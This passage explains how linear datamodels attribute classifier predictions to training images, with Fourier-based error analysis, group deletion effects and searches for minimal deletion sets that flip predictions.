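A lower α also means a weaker classifier. At α = 10%, the datamodels describe networks trained on 5,000 images, which classify 71.6% of the test set correctly, compared with 93% for networks trained on the full training set. Large groups of training images are easier to detect at this α, but the datamodels describe how networks trained on this smaller amount of data use them.

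### The with-and-without estimate as a regression

The with-and-without comparison that Feldman and Zhang introduced turns out to be a regression as well. Ilyas and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 1, which applies to random halves of a training set of n examples. Record for each network whether it classified the target correctly, and mark each training example as +1 if it was in the subset and −1 if not. Fit the weights w_OLS by ordinary least squares, without a penalty. Let w_infl be the list of influences from the with-and-without comparison. As the number of networks grows without limit,

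(1 + 2/n) · w_OLS − ½ · w_infl → 0

The weights are half the influences because an example's entry changes by 2, from −1 to +1, when the example is added to the subset. The factor 1 + 2/n corrects for the fixed size of the subsets, and for 50,000 examples it is 1.00004. So the with-and-without comparison gives a linear datamodel of correctness, up to a change of scale.

The lasso on margins predicted much better than the other method, although one might have expected them to do equally well. To find out why, the researchers changed one component at a time. The last column of the table gives the probability that an estimator assigns a higher prediction to a network that classifies the target correctly than to one that misclassifies it. Guessing would score 0.5.

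| Estimator | Networks | Output | Rank correlation | Mean squared error | Chance of correct ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With-and-without | 25,000 | Correctness | 0.028 | – | 0.529 |
| With-and-without | 100,000 | Correctness | 0.053 | – | 0.555 |
| With-and-without | 100,000 | Margin | 0.213 | 2.052 | 0.653 |
| Lasso | 100,000 | Margin | 0.320 | 1.382 | 0.724 |

Switching from correctness to margins raised the correlation most. It helped even in the last column, where the target is correctness itself. Margins are more informative because they measure how close each network came to changing its answer. Using the lasso instead of the with-and-without estimate then raised the correlation by half and cut the squared error by a third.

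These results don't contradict the lemma, which applies to an unlimited number of networks. With 100,000 networks, half of them trained with a given image, each estimated influence on correctness has a typical error of at most about 0.003. That is precise enough to identify a strongly influential image. But a prediction adds up 50,000 of these estimates, each multiplied by ½ or −½, and the errors accumulate to about 0.35 on a scale where the true output lies between 0 and 1. This effect appeared in the experiments, where the with-and-without estimates separated correct from incorrect networks far better on the subsets used to compute them than on new subsets.

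Feldman and Zhang were looking for pairs of images with strong influence and did not try to predict outputs. Their estimator suits the search for such pairs, and the comparison does not undermine their results on memorization.

### How many networks a sparse fit needs

If only a few training examples matter for a prediction, a lasso can in principle find them by training fewer networks than there are training examples. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) worked out how the required number of networks grows in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*. They estimate an example's average marginal effect, the expected change in a model's output from adding the example to a random subset of the training data.

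They vary the subset size by drawing an inclusion probability p at random for each subset, then including each example with that probability. They do this because of an experiment on a poisoned version of CIFAR-10, in which an attacker plants mislabeled training images bearing a small mark so that the model misclassifies any image with that mark. Removing a random half of the training data did not change the model's score for the attacker's label. The score changed only in smaller subsets, with roughly 10% to 50% of the data, and nobody could have known that range in advance.

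When subset sizes vary, the presence of one example predicts the presence of others, because large subsets contain most of the examples and small ones contain few. An ordinary regression could then attribute the benefit of a larger training set to individual examples. To avoid this, Lin and colleagues encode an example as 1/p if it is in the subset and −1/(1 − p) if it isn't, where p is the probability of inclusion, and divide both values by a constant. The encoded values average zero for every p, which removes the correlation between examples. They prove that, with unlimited data, the least-squares weights equal the average marginal effects up to a known scale.

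Averaging the marginal effect uniformly over all p between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a total payoff among the players who produced it. For the two frog photographs, where either one is enough, each photograph's effect at inclusion probability p is 1 − p. This averages to 0.5, so each photograph gets half the credit.

With a limited number of networks M, the result depends on how many of the N training examples have an effect that is not zero. Call this number k. For a suitable penalty, and once M is at least k(1 + log(N/k)), the total error in the rescaled weights is, with high probability, at most

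C · √( k · log(N) / M )

The total error here is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, and C is a constant. To keep the error fixed, M must grow in proportion to k · log(N). Doubling the training set from 50,000 to 100,000 examples requires about 6% more networks if k stays the same, while doubling k requires twice as many. With earlier methods for estimating Shapley values, the number of networks needed grew slightly faster than N.

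The bound cannot be used to calculate how many networks to train for a particular dataset, because C is unknown and k usually is too. Lin and colleagues describe the assumption that k is small as strong, and they prove a version in which the other effects only have to be approximately negligible. The assumption is most plausible for planted data and for unusual targets that depend on a few examples.

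Their experiments with poisoned data gave concrete numbers for the bound, because they knew k and which images the method should find. To avoid false alarms, they gave every training example a "knockoff", an artificial entry drawn with the same probabilities but with no effect on the subset. They selected an example only if its weight was sufficiently larger than its knockoff's. With 50 poisoned images among 50,000, about 12,500 networks were enough for a precision of 96.9% (the share of selected images that were poisoned), but the method found only 54.4% of the poisoned images. With about 18,700 networks, produced by fine-tuning an already trained model on each subset instead of training from scratch, it found 87.1% at a similar precision.

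These pools are much smaller than the 300,000 networks behind the CIFAR-10 datamodels, but the tasks differ. A poisoned image is designed to have a strong effect, and the method only has to find it. A datamodel has to predict the margin on an ordinary photograph, which may depend on many training images with small effects. Still, 10,000 networks with a lasso penalty gave a better result than 300,000 without one, which shows that favoring few nonzero weights is useful for ordinary photographs too.

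Grouping the training data can further reduce the number of networks needed. Lin and colleagues divided product reviews by 300,000 users into 300 groups of 1,000 users and poisoned the data from 15 users in two of the groups. For each training subset, they randomly selected groups, then users within those groups. They ran one regression on the 300 groups to identify suspicious ones, then another on only the users within those. With 1,500 models, this found 60% of the poisoned users with almost no false alarms, while the method without groups had not yet found any.

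## Mathematical analysis of why a linear fit works and when it fails

To explain why linear datamodels fit deep networks, Saunshi and colleagues treat training as a function that turns a list of included examples into a number, ignoring how the network works inside. They study this function with Fourier analysis, which breaks a complicated function into a sum of simple ones. This gives exact formulas for the weights of the best linear datamodel and for its error, but only partly explains why the error is often small.

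### Splitting an output into separate effects and interactions

Given a training set of N examples and one target example, a random subset includes each training example independently with probability p. Saunshi and colleagues represent the subset by an inclusion vector s, where sᵢ is +1 if example i is in the subset and −1, instead of 0, if it is not. The function f(s) is the output on the target after training on that subset, averaged over random seeds, so it has one value for each of the 2^N subsets. Estimating one of these values takes perhaps 10 to 50 training runs on the same subset.

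The next step is to standardize the entries. Each sᵢ has mean μ = 2p − 1 and standard deviation σ = 2√(p(1 − p)), so define

uᵢ = (sᵢ − μ) / σ

which has mean 0 and variance 1. At p = 0.5, uᵢ is simply +1 or −1. At p = 0.9, it is 1/3 for an included example and −3 for a missing one, because absence is rarer.

Now take every possible group of training examples and multiply the standardized entries of its members. A single example gives uᵢ, a pair gives uᵢuⱼ, and the empty group gives the constant 1. These 2^N products are the p-biased Fourier basis, and every function of the subset is a weighted sum of them:

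f(s) = c_∅ + Σ cᵢuᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + …

The numbers c are the Fourier coefficients. A coefficient's degree is the number of examples in its group. Degree-1 coefficients therefore describe the separate effects of individual examples, and coefficients of degree 2 or more describe interactions among examples.

The members of this basis are uncorrelated. In the product of two different members, at least one uᵢ appears exactly once. That uᵢ is independent of the other factors and has mean zero, so the whole product has mean zero. The mean square of f is therefore the sum of its squared coefficients (Parseval's identity).

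For the two near-duplicate frog photographs, where the output is 1 if at least one of them is in the subset, the expansion at p = 0.5 has four terms:

f = 0.75 + 0.25·u_A + 0.25·u_B − 0.25·u_A·u_B

This formula correctly gives 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 when both photographs are missing, and 1 when at least one is present.

### The best linear datamodel

A linear datamodel can reproduce the constant and the degree-1 terms of the expansion, but none of the others. Because the terms are uncorrelated, the best strategy is to match the terms it can reproduce exactly, and the rest becomes its error. This is the core of Theorem 2.2 in Saunshi and colleagues' paper. For a fit without a penalty and an unlimited number of networks,

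weight of example i = (2/σ) · cᵢ

leftover error = sum of the squares of all coefficients of degree 2 or more

The factor 2/σ converts back to entries of 0 and 1, because adding an example to the subset raises uᵢ by 2/σ. At p = 0.5, σ is 1, so each frog photograph has a weight of 0.5. The only interaction coefficient is −0.25, so the error is its square, 0.0625. The weight and the error both match the earlier direct calculation.

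The theorem also shows how a penalty changes the weights. The lasso problem splits into a separate problem for each training example. Its solution moves every degree-1 coefficient toward zero by λ/σ and sets a coefficient to exactly zero if its magnitude is smaller than that. A ridge penalty, which uses the squares of the weights instead of their absolute values, divides every weight by the same factor, 1 + 4λ/σ², so it shrinks weights without removing any. Ilyas and colleagues had proved that the weights match average influences, but only for random halves of the training set. This theorem covers every p.

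### How the weights change with p

The coefficients depend on how subsets are drawn, so a different p gives different coefficients for the same f. For the frog photographs, the interaction coefficient is −p(1 − p) and each linear weight is 1 − p, the chance that the other photograph is missing.

| p | Weight of each photograph | Sum of the weights | Leftover error | Share of the output's variance explained |
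|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.0081 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0625 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0081 | 18% |

Removing both photographs from the full training set changes the output by 1. Only the weights fitted at p = 0.5 add up to 1, and those fitted at p = 0.9 predict a change of 0.2. The average error at p = 0.9 is still tiny, because 99% of the subsets drawn at that rate contain at least one of the photographs, and for these the datamodel predicts 0.91 or 1.01 when the true output is 1. For the remaining 1%, it predicts 0.81 when the true output is 0. A datamodel can therefore have a small average error but a very large error on the subsets that matter to someone deleting data.

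A higher p can also improve the fit. Suppose instead that the network gets the target right only if both photographs are in the subset. The best linear fit then explains 95% of the variance at p = 0.9 and only 18% at p = 0.1, the reverse of the pattern for duplicates. No single p suits both redundant examples and examples that help only when they appear together.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* describes this dependence by plotting an example's average effect against the inclusion probability p. The resulting curve is a polynomial in p. Its value at p = 1 is the leave-one-out effect, and its average over all p from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value. If training examples don't interact in their effect on an output, every example's curve is flat. But a flat curve doesn't prove there are no interactions, because they can cancel. For example, if A raises the output whenever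 B is present and lowers it by the same amount whenever C is present, A's average effect is zero at every p.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* gives another derivation, which starts from the full training set. It treats each example's inclusion as a variable that can take any value from 0 to 1, and approximates the output near the point where every variable is 1. An example's linear weight is then approximately the slope of the output with respect to its variable, plus (p − 1) times the sum of its interactions with the other examples. A further correction is needed if the output curves as the example's own variable changes. With both frog photographs present, the slope for each is 0 and their interaction is −1, so the formula again gives 1 − p.

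Influence functions estimate the slope, so they should agree with linear datamodels when interactions are weak and higher-order effects are small. In the paper's experiment with 455 training points, leave-one-out effects had a correlation of 0.98 with linear weights and 0.97 with influence functions. However, each subset contained 430 of the 455 points. With p that close to 1, the shift would be small even if the interactions were strong.

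### Noise stability

The formulas so far hold for any function, even one that no linear datamodel could fit. To explain why datamodels of deep networks do well, Saunshi and colleagues use noise stability, which measures how similar a function's values are on two overlapping subsets.

Draw a subset s at random. To create its partner s′, go through the training set and, for each example, keep its status (in or out) with probability ρ. Otherwise, decide afresh, including it with probability p. The two subsets are identical when ρ = 1 and independent when ρ = 0. The noise stability is the average product of the two outputs:

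h(ρ) = average of f(s) · f(s′) = W₀ + W₁ρ + W₂ρ² + …

Here W_k is the sum of the squared coefficients of degree k. Each example's standardized entries in the two subsets have correlation ρ, so a product of k entries contributes a factor of ρ^k. The contribution of interactions among many examples therefore shrinks fastest as the subsets become less similar.

Dividing h(ρ) by the mean square of f gives the normalized noise stability, h̄(ρ), which is at most 1. Theorem 3.1 turns it into a limit on the error of the best linear datamodel:

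leftover error / mean square of f ≤ (1 − h̄(ρ)) / (1 − ρ²)

Let r be the share of the mean square that comes from interactions. Moving from identical subsets to ρ-correlated ones multiplies the interactions' contribution by at most ρ², so h̄(ρ) is at most 1 − r(1 − ρ²). Rearranging gives r ≤ (1 − h̄(ρ))/(1 − ρ²). For the frog photographs at p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, h̄ is about 0.77, so the bound is 0.23. The true value is 0.083.

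The remaining step is to argue that h̄ is high for real networks. Saunshi and colleagues give an intuitive argument for this. One can draw two correlated subsets by first choosing the examples they share and then adding different random examples to each. With a large training set, the additions should not change the network's behaviour on a test image very much. They do not prove this, and a proof would be hard without assumptions about the network and the data.

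The argument also has a gap even if the intuition is right, because high stability might mean only that the output barely depends on the subset. A function that never changes has a normalized noise stability of exactly 1, and a constant counts as a linear function, as the paper acknowledges. This is a particular concern when ρ is small. With p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, each subset shares 52.5% of its examples with its partner, compared with 50% for unrelated subsets. If outputs are similar even then, a constant would predict them nearly as well as a datamodel.

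We can use the same formula to test whether the variation that does exist is linear. The correlation between the outputs on paired subsets is exactly ρ if f is linear and lower if f has interactions. For the frog photographs at p = 0.5, the correlation at ρ = 0.5 is 0.42.

### Estimating the leftover error without fitting a datamodel

Noise stability also has a more practical use, which is finding the error of the best linear datamodel without fitting one. Fitting and testing a linear datamodel generally takes a number of networks proportional to N, but the error is a single number, and h(ρ) contains enough information to find it.

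Saunshi and colleagues estimate h at 0, ρ and 2ρ by training networks on pairs of correlated subsets and averaging the products of their outputs. They fit a quadratic curve through the three values, with no negative coefficients allowed. The curve's constant term estimates W₀ and its slope at zero estimates W₁. They also estimate h(1), which is the mean square of f and so the total of all the W's. Then

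leftover error ≈ h(1) − W₀ − W₁

For the frog photographs at p = 0.5, the values of h at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 are 0.5625, 0.575625 and 0.59. The curve through them has a constant term of 0.5625 and a slope of 0.125 at 0. Since h(1) is 0.75, the estimate is 0.75 − 0.5625 − 0.125 = 0.0625. This is exact because no interaction in this example involves more than two photographs.

By Theorem 3.2, about 1/ε³ training runs, up to a constant factor, are enough to estimate the leftover error to within ε with high probability, regardless of the size of the training set. Ordinary regression would need on the order of N/ε² runs. The exponent in 1/ε³ comes from balancing two errors in the slope. Interactions among three or more examples bend the curve and bias the slope by about ρ², so ρ can't be too large. But reducing ρ moves the three points closer together, which increases the effect of sampling noise.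 With n runs, that noise is about 1/√n and causes a slope error of about 1/(ρ√n). Choosing ρ near √ε and n near 1/ε³ makes both errors about ε. The proof assumes that f has a limited range.

Other researchers have since used the leftover-error estimator to check datamodels that they did not compute themselves. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, consider a company that pays people for their data in proportion to the attribution weights. An outsider with little computing power can retrain a few networks and find that the company's weights have a mean squared error of, say, 0.22, but can't tell from this whether the best possible weights would have an error of 0.21 or 0.022. A company could halve all the weights to halve its payments, and the outsider would have nothing to compare the larger error to. The estimator provides that comparison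 by estimating the error of the best possible weights.

Karchmer and colleagues also reduce the number of training runs the outsider must do from about 1/ε³ to about 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is ten thousand runs instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. The outsider chooses the subsets and random seeds, the company trains the networks, and the outsider repeats a random selection of the runs to catch false results. Karchmer and colleagues prove that the estimate stays accurate if a few false results go undetected. Outputs must again have a limited range, and the outsider must be able to reproduce a training run closely enough to tell an honest result from a false one.

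### A test on 1,000 images

Saunshi and colleagues tested the estimator on CIFAR-10, with the margin as the output. They used a pool of 10,000 training images and set p = 0.5, so each network trained on about 5,000. These networks classified about 71% of the test images correctly. For each of three values of ρ (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), they drew 600 pairs of subsets and trained ten networks on every subset, or 12,000 networks per value.

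The normalized noise stability was above 0.9 for about 44% of 1,000 test images. For almost half of the images, the estimated leftover error was less than 0.1 times the mean square of the margin. The fit was best for images that the networks classified confidently, whether correctly or incorrectly, and worst for images near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero.

The normalized error of 0.1 is less impressive than it looks because the error is divided by the mean square of the margin, which includes the square of the average margin. An image with a large average margin can therefore have a small normalized error even if the datamodel explains little of the variance. A datamodel with only an intercept would have a normalized error below 0.1 on any image whose average margin is more than three times the standard deviation of its margin across subsets. For the frog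 photographs, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the normalized error from 0.083 to 0.008, even though the share of the variance that the fit explains falls from 67% to 18%.

The poor results near the decision boundary may partly have the same cause. When the average margin is near zero, the denominator is small, so the same leftover error is a larger fraction of it. Saunshi and colleagues left the finding for future work. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* provides some independent evidence that the difficulty is real. It trained a small network on subsets of points from near its decision boundary and found that certain combinations of points switched the prediction for a test point, which a linear surrogate missed. However, this was only one illustrative example.

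The estimates are somewhat noisy. Fitting a cubic curve instead of a quadratic one made little difference, but estimates based on ρ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1 had a rank correlation of only about 0.8. Adding the point at ρ = 1 to the curve made the estimates more reliable, although the theorem does not use that point. Saunshi and colleagues compared these versions only with one another, not with the errors of fitted datamodels.

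The experiment also did not show that the method needs fewer trained networks than regression. It used 24,000 networks for ρ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2 alone, more than twice the number of images in the pool. The advantage over regression should appear with much larger training sets, since the required number of networks does not grow with N.

### The effect of removing a group

People often want to know what would happen if a whole group of examples disappeared, and the usual estimate is the sum of the members' weights. The Fourier expansion shows exactly what this sum leaves out. Deleting a group D fixes the standardized entry of each member at −√(p/(1 − p)). If we then average over the other examples, every term that involves one of them vanishes, and only terms made up entirely of members of D remain. This gives Theorem 4.1:

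average effect of deleting D = p · (sum of the weights in D) − Σ (−√(p/(1 − p)))^|G| · c_G

The second sum runs over every group G of two or more members of D, and |G| is the size of G. The first part has a factor of p because a random subset contains each member with probability p, and deleting an absent member changes nothing.

For the frog photographs at p = 0.5, the weights contribute 0.5 and the interaction contributes 0.25. The total is 0.75, as it should be, because three quarters of the subsets contain at least one of the photographs. At p = 0.9, the weights contribute only 0.18 of a total effect of 0.99.

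Saunshi and colleagues prove that the interaction part is smaller than the square root of the leftover error, divided by (1 − p)^(|D|/2). This limit grows exponentially with the group size |D|. At p = 0.5, with a leftover error of 1/16, it is 256 for a group of 20, which is useless for an output between 0 and 1. A good fit on random subsets therefore gives no mathematical guarantee about the effect of removing large groups. When Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of training images and retrained, the effects grew roughly in proportion to group size or more slowly, so something about real networks must prevent the worst case.

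The worst case is plausible, though. Saunshi and colleagues construct an example from the long-tail idea that a network needs to see enough related examples to classify an unusual image. Suppose that a target has 20 related training photographs and that the network classifies it correctly exactly when more than half of them are in the subset. At p = 0.9, a subset contains about 18 of them, and including or leaving out one photograph changes the result only if exactly 10 of the other 19 are present. This happens about three times in 100,000, so each photograph has a weight of about 0.00003.

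Deleting five of the photographs lowers the average output by about 0.013, which is 79 times the sum of their weights. Deleting ten guarantees failure, because at most ten remain. The output then falls from almost 1 to 0, a drop about 3,100 times as large as the weights predict.

According to Lemma 4.2 in the paper, when p is above 0.5, the effect of deleting a group of k related photographs is at least (2(1 − p))^(−(k−1)) / k times the sum of the individual effects. This bound is too strong to hold in general. For the group of five, it gives a factor of 125, but the exact factor is 79. For the group of ten, it would imply a change in output of about 63, when the largest possible change is 1. The proof's approximation of the relevant probabilities works only when the deleted group is a small part of the related photographs. The conclusion that weights can underestimate a group's effect by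 a rapidly growing factor still holds.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) had already found milder underestimates. It retrained logistic regression models without large, coherent groups of training points and compared the actual effects with the sums of the points' estimated influences. The sums tracked the actual effects well but were usually too small. The paper points out that a cluster of similar points could in principle have a large joint effect even if removing any one of them barely matters.

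### Why margins make the sum more accurate

In the threshold example, the weights are tiny because the probability of a correct answer is close to its maximum of 1. Margins have no upper limit, and Saunshi and colleagues argue that this may explain why linear datamodels of margins work as well as they do for groups.

They replace the sharp threshold with a smooth one. Let q be the share of the related photographs that are in the subset, and let the probability of a correct answer be

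P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(q − β)))

where β is the threshold and k sets how steep the curve is. The logarithm of the odds, log(P / (1 − P)), is then simply k(q − β). This is a linear function of which photographs are present, so it has no interaction coefficients, and a group's effect equals the sum of its members' effects.

With 20 photographs, k = 20 and β = 0.5, the log-odds are 10 when all the photographs are present and fall by 1 for each one removed. Removing one photograph lowers the probability from 0.99995 to 0.99988, but removing ten lowers it to 0.5. Someone who looked only at the probability after removing one photograph would conclude that each was irrelevant, even though each contributes equally to the log-odds.

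The result is a helpful illustration, but it follows directly from the choice of curve, because Saunshi and colleagues picked the one function whose inverse is the log-odds. With a perfectly sharp threshold, as in their lemma, the log-odds would be infinite and the argument would not apply. Their log-odds also compare the correct class with all the other classes combined, whereas the margin in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments compares it with the strongest competing class. Still, the example shows that the same training process can look additive or strongly interactive depending on which output one measures.

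This theory has influenced later methods. *TRAK* (2023), which uses gradients to estimate how training examples affect a model's outputs, chose the log-odds as its output for classifiers, citing both the theory and earlier experiments with datamodels.

Groups can have effects far from the sum of their members' effects even in ordinary linear regression, where outputs have no upper limit. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows this for a dataset containing several copies of one data point. Removing one copy has little effect because the remaining copies keep the fit nearly unchanged. Removing all c copies has an effect (1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the sum of the individual effects, where h is a copy's leverage, meaning how strongly the fit at that point depends on the point's own value. This factor is about nine for ten copies with a leverage of 0.09, and it grows without limit as ch approaches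 1. The paper also describes cancellation, in which removing two points together has a smaller effect than removing one of them. Near-duplicates in an image collection could plausibly cause the same problem for margins.

### Results at one p and at another

Every result in this analysis is for subsets drawn at a single value of p. Saunshi and colleagues call this a limitation, because a function can in principle behave very differently at p = 0.5 and p = 0.6.

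A datamodel that fits well at one value of p can fail at another. As an extreme example, suppose training sets are drawn from a pool of 50,000 examples, and an output is 1 if the set has fewer than 27,500 examples and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.5, subsets contain 25,000 examples, give or take a few hundred, so the output is almost always 1. Its normalized noise stability is almost exactly 1, and a datamodel that always predicts 1 has almost no error. At p = 0.6, subsets contain about 30,000 examples, so the same datamodel would be wrong almost every time.

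Saunshi and colleagues expect that real networks do not change so abruptly when the training set grows by 20%, and they are probably right. They suggest combining theory and experiments to describe this kind of stability mathematically. Until someone does, a low leftover error at p = 0.5 is not evidence about a model trained on the full dataset.

### Outputs that need several groups of data at once

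Later theory identifies tasks where a linear fit should do badly. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* considers questions that a model can answer only if its training data included k different groups of facts, as when each group supplies one step in a chain of reasoning. The paper proves that the output then contains an interaction among all k groups. For one such question at p = 0.5, the Fourier formulas imply that the best linear datamodel explains 67% of the variance when k = 2, 43% when k = 3 and less than 10% when k = 6. At p = 0.9 and k = 6 it explains 76%, because most training subsets then include all the groups or all but one.

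The paper also reports an experiment with small transformers trained on a reasoning task with 24 groups of training data, some of them interchangeable and others useful only in combination. The linear datamodel had a normalized squared error of 0.687 when fitted to 512 training subsets, and doubling the number of subsets to 1,024 reduced the error only to 0.669. Surrogates with interaction terms had much lower errors on the same subsets, so most of the linear datamodel's error came from its linear form rather than from having too few retrained models. The researchers built the task to contain strong interactions, so the result shows that linear datamodels can fail on trained networks, but not how often they fail on ordinary data.

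## Removing chosen training images to flip a prediction

No theory guarantees that summing the datamodel weights of a large group of training images will predict the effect of deleting the group, so Ilyas and colleagues tested this experimentally. They deleted images chosen for their likely effect on one target, retrained, and compared the change in the target's margin with the datamodel's prediction. This is harder than predicting outputs for new random subsets, because the deletions remove the images that matter most for the target and leave nearly everything else in place.

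### Predicted and measured effects

The predicted effect of deleting a set of images is the sum of their datamodel weights. The measured effect is the average margin of networks trained on all the images minus the average margin of networks trained without the set. The researchers trained 20 networks for most of the deleted sets. For the full training set, they averaged over 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and 500 on FMoW.

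The targets were 300 random test images from CIFAR-10, 30 per class, and 100 from FMoW. For each target, the researchers selected sets of 10 to 1,280 training images (at most 640 on FMoW) in five ways. They took the images with the largest datamodel weights, and separately those with the most negative weights, whose removal should raise the margin. They also took the images ranked highest by influence functions (applied only to the network's last layer), by TracIn, and by distance in a trained network's internal representation. TracIn compares the gradients of a training image and the target at several points during training.

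The predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on FMoW, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.94. These figures pool all targets, set sizes and selection methods. Pooling makes a high correlation easier to get, because deleting 1,280 important images has a larger effect than deleting 10. But the relationship was still roughly linear for five targets that the researchers plotted separately. A correlation also doesn't test whether the predicted effects are the right size, since doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged.

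The researchers then looked for deletions that the datamodels would predict badly. When they deleted up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the training set, the actual effects were more scattered around the predictions but still correlated strongly with them. Deleting up to 2,560 images to which the datamodels gave zero weight had almost no effect, as predicted. The correlation was lower for images that TracIn or influence functions rated as harmful to the prediction, and deleting these images had much smaller effects. Datamodels fitted to the 9-layer network also predicted the effects of the same deletions on an 18-layer network, though less accurately.

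The exponential errors that are possible in theory did not appear in these experiments. The experiments can't rule them out for every group of training images, because the researchers tested at most a few dozen groups per target.

### Searching for the smallest set

If datamodels can predict the effects of deletions, they can also help find deletions that change a prediction. Ilyas and colleagues define a target's data support as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes retrained networks misclassify the target on average, meaning that their mean margin is below zero. The mean can be negative even when most of the networks are right. For example, if nine networks have a margin of 1 and a tenth has a margin of −10, the mean is −0.1.

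Finding the data support exactly would require retraining without every possible set, so the researchers used the datamodel to decide which sets to try:

1. Rank the training images by their weight in the target's datamodel.
2. For k = 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280, delete the k images with the largest weights and train 20 networks on the rest.
3. Draw a line through the average margins at these values of k, never letting it rise as k increases, and find where it crosses zero.
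4. Add 20% to that number of images.

This takes up to 160 networks per target, in addition to the pool used to fit the datamodels. The last step is necessary because the estimated crossing point is noisy. When the researchers deleted exactly the estimated number of images and retrained, only 67% of the targets flipped. A deletion meant to bring the margin to exactly zero can easily leave it slightly above. When they deleted 20% more images, 92% of the targets flipped.

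About half of the 300 CIFAR-10 targets had an estimated data support of 250 images or fewer. The paper's introduction gives the figure as fewer than 200, or 0.4% of the training set. The added 20% might explain the difference, since 200 × 1.2 = 240, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two numbers. Over a quarter of the targets needed fewer than 100 deletions, and a fifth needed fewer than 40. Some of the easiest targets may have needed none, because the researchers chose targets at random and networks trained on the full dataset misclassify 7% of the test images.

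They ran the same search with the other rankings in place of datamodel weights. The best of these needed over 600 deletions to flip a fifth of the targets, and retraining confirmed only about 60% of its estimates. Datamodels did much better, but the comparison is uneven because they used the outputs of hundreds of thousands of networks, while the other methods needed one or a few. Still, averaging the representation distances over 1,000 networks did not improve them, so the number of networks does not fully explain the gap.

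Once the datamodel exists, it can also be used to estimate the data support without further retraining. The estimate is the number of weights, counted from the largest down, needed for their sum to exceed the target's average margin. These estimates correlated strongly with those from retraining, though only retraining can confirm that removing a particular set of images flips the prediction.

### Why the search gives only an upper bound

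Suppose that deleting 40 particular images makes retrained networks misclassify a target. The target's data support then contains at most 40 images, because removing those 40 is enough. But removing a different set of 15 might also be enough. Proving that at least 15 deletions are necessary would require showing that every set of 14 or fewer fails. CIFAR-10 has about 1.25 billion pairs of training images, so even ruling out all the pairs would take over a billion retraining runs.

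The search would find the smallest set if the datamodel were exactly right, because choosing the k images with the largest weights works best when their effects add up. This rule fails when data points interact. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) explains that some reinforce each other and others mask each other's effects. In the earlier example of ten near-identical photographs, each weight is close to zero at α = 50%, so the search would delete many other images first and overestimate the data support. *Most Influential Subset Selection* describes the greedy methods for this kind of problem as approximate, and their failures are clearest in work on statistical conclusions.

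A small confirmed set is therefore good evidence that a prediction depends on few images, but a large one may only mean that the search missed a smaller set. The estimates for CIFAR-10 may overstate how many deletions are needed, and a better search could only lower them. Similarly, if one method finds smaller sets than another, it is better at searching, but the comparison doesn't show how close either method came to the minimum.

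Exhaustive search is possible in very small problems. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) looks for changes to training labels that would change a neural network's prediction. On its smaller datasets, it allows only one label to change, so there are no more candidates than training examples. Where trying every candidate was feasible, the paper could compare the changes its method found with all those that work.

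### Mislabeling images instead of deleting them

Ilyas and colleagues also tested mislabeling the chosen images instead of removing them. For each of the 300 targets, they found the wrong class with the highest average score among networks trained on the full dataset. They gave that label to the training images with the largest datamodel weights, in sets of 2 to 256, and estimated how many mislabeled images would bring the margin to zero. For half of the targets, the estimate was 35 images or fewer, at most 0.07% of the training set.

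Here the datamodel only suggests which images to relabel, and the result comes from retraining the network with the new labels. Mislabeling needs fewer images than deletion because it both removes support for the correct class and trains the network to assign the wrong class to images like the target.

A target that is easy to flip by mislabeling training images doesn't necessarily have a small data support. A typical photograph of a horse may have hundreds of similar training images, so deleting 35 of them would barely change the margin. Mislabeling the same 35 as deer could still flip the prediction if the network learned to classify that kind of photograph as a deer.

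### Flipping the predictions of text classifiers

For simple models, the search can take much less computation. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, studied logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes from a weighted sum of a text's features. The features were either word counts (a bag of words) or numerical representations from BERT, a pretrained language model. With the penalty they used, logistic regression has a single best solution, so random seeds don't complicate the results as they do with deep networks.

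They estimate the effect of removing each training example with an influence function:

change in the target's predicted probability ≈ (1/N) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

Here N is the number of training examples, ∇L(zᵢ) is the gradient of the loss on example i, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The term (1/N) · H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ) estimates how the model's parameters would change if example i were removed from the training set. Multiplying it by ∇f(x), the gradient of the target's predicted probability, gives an estimate of the resulting change in the prediction.

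The simple algorithm sorts the examples by this estimate, with those most helpful to the current prediction first, and adds up the estimated changes until the total is large enough to cross the classification threshold. If it reaches the end of the training set first, it reports failure. An iterative version then tries to shrink the set of selected examples. It adjusts the parameters as though that set had been removed, recalculates the influences of its members, and looks for a smaller set among them. It stops when the set no longer shrinks, after 2.3 passes on average.

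The researchers tested both versions on five datasets with 6,920 to 18,000 training examples. The last two columns of the table show results for the iterative version as percentages of all test examples.

| Dataset | Features | Average set, simple version | Average set, iterative version | Set found | Prediction flipped after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | Word counts | 247 | 151 | 78% | 78% |
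| Movie reviews | BERT | 484 | 303 | 79% | 72% |
| Essay grades | Word counts | 352 | 134 | 12% | 11% |
| Essay grades | BERT | 484 | 135 | 9% | 8% |
| Emotions | Word counts | 500 | 345 | 91% | 91% |
| Emotions | BERT | 524 | 327 | 83% | 71% |
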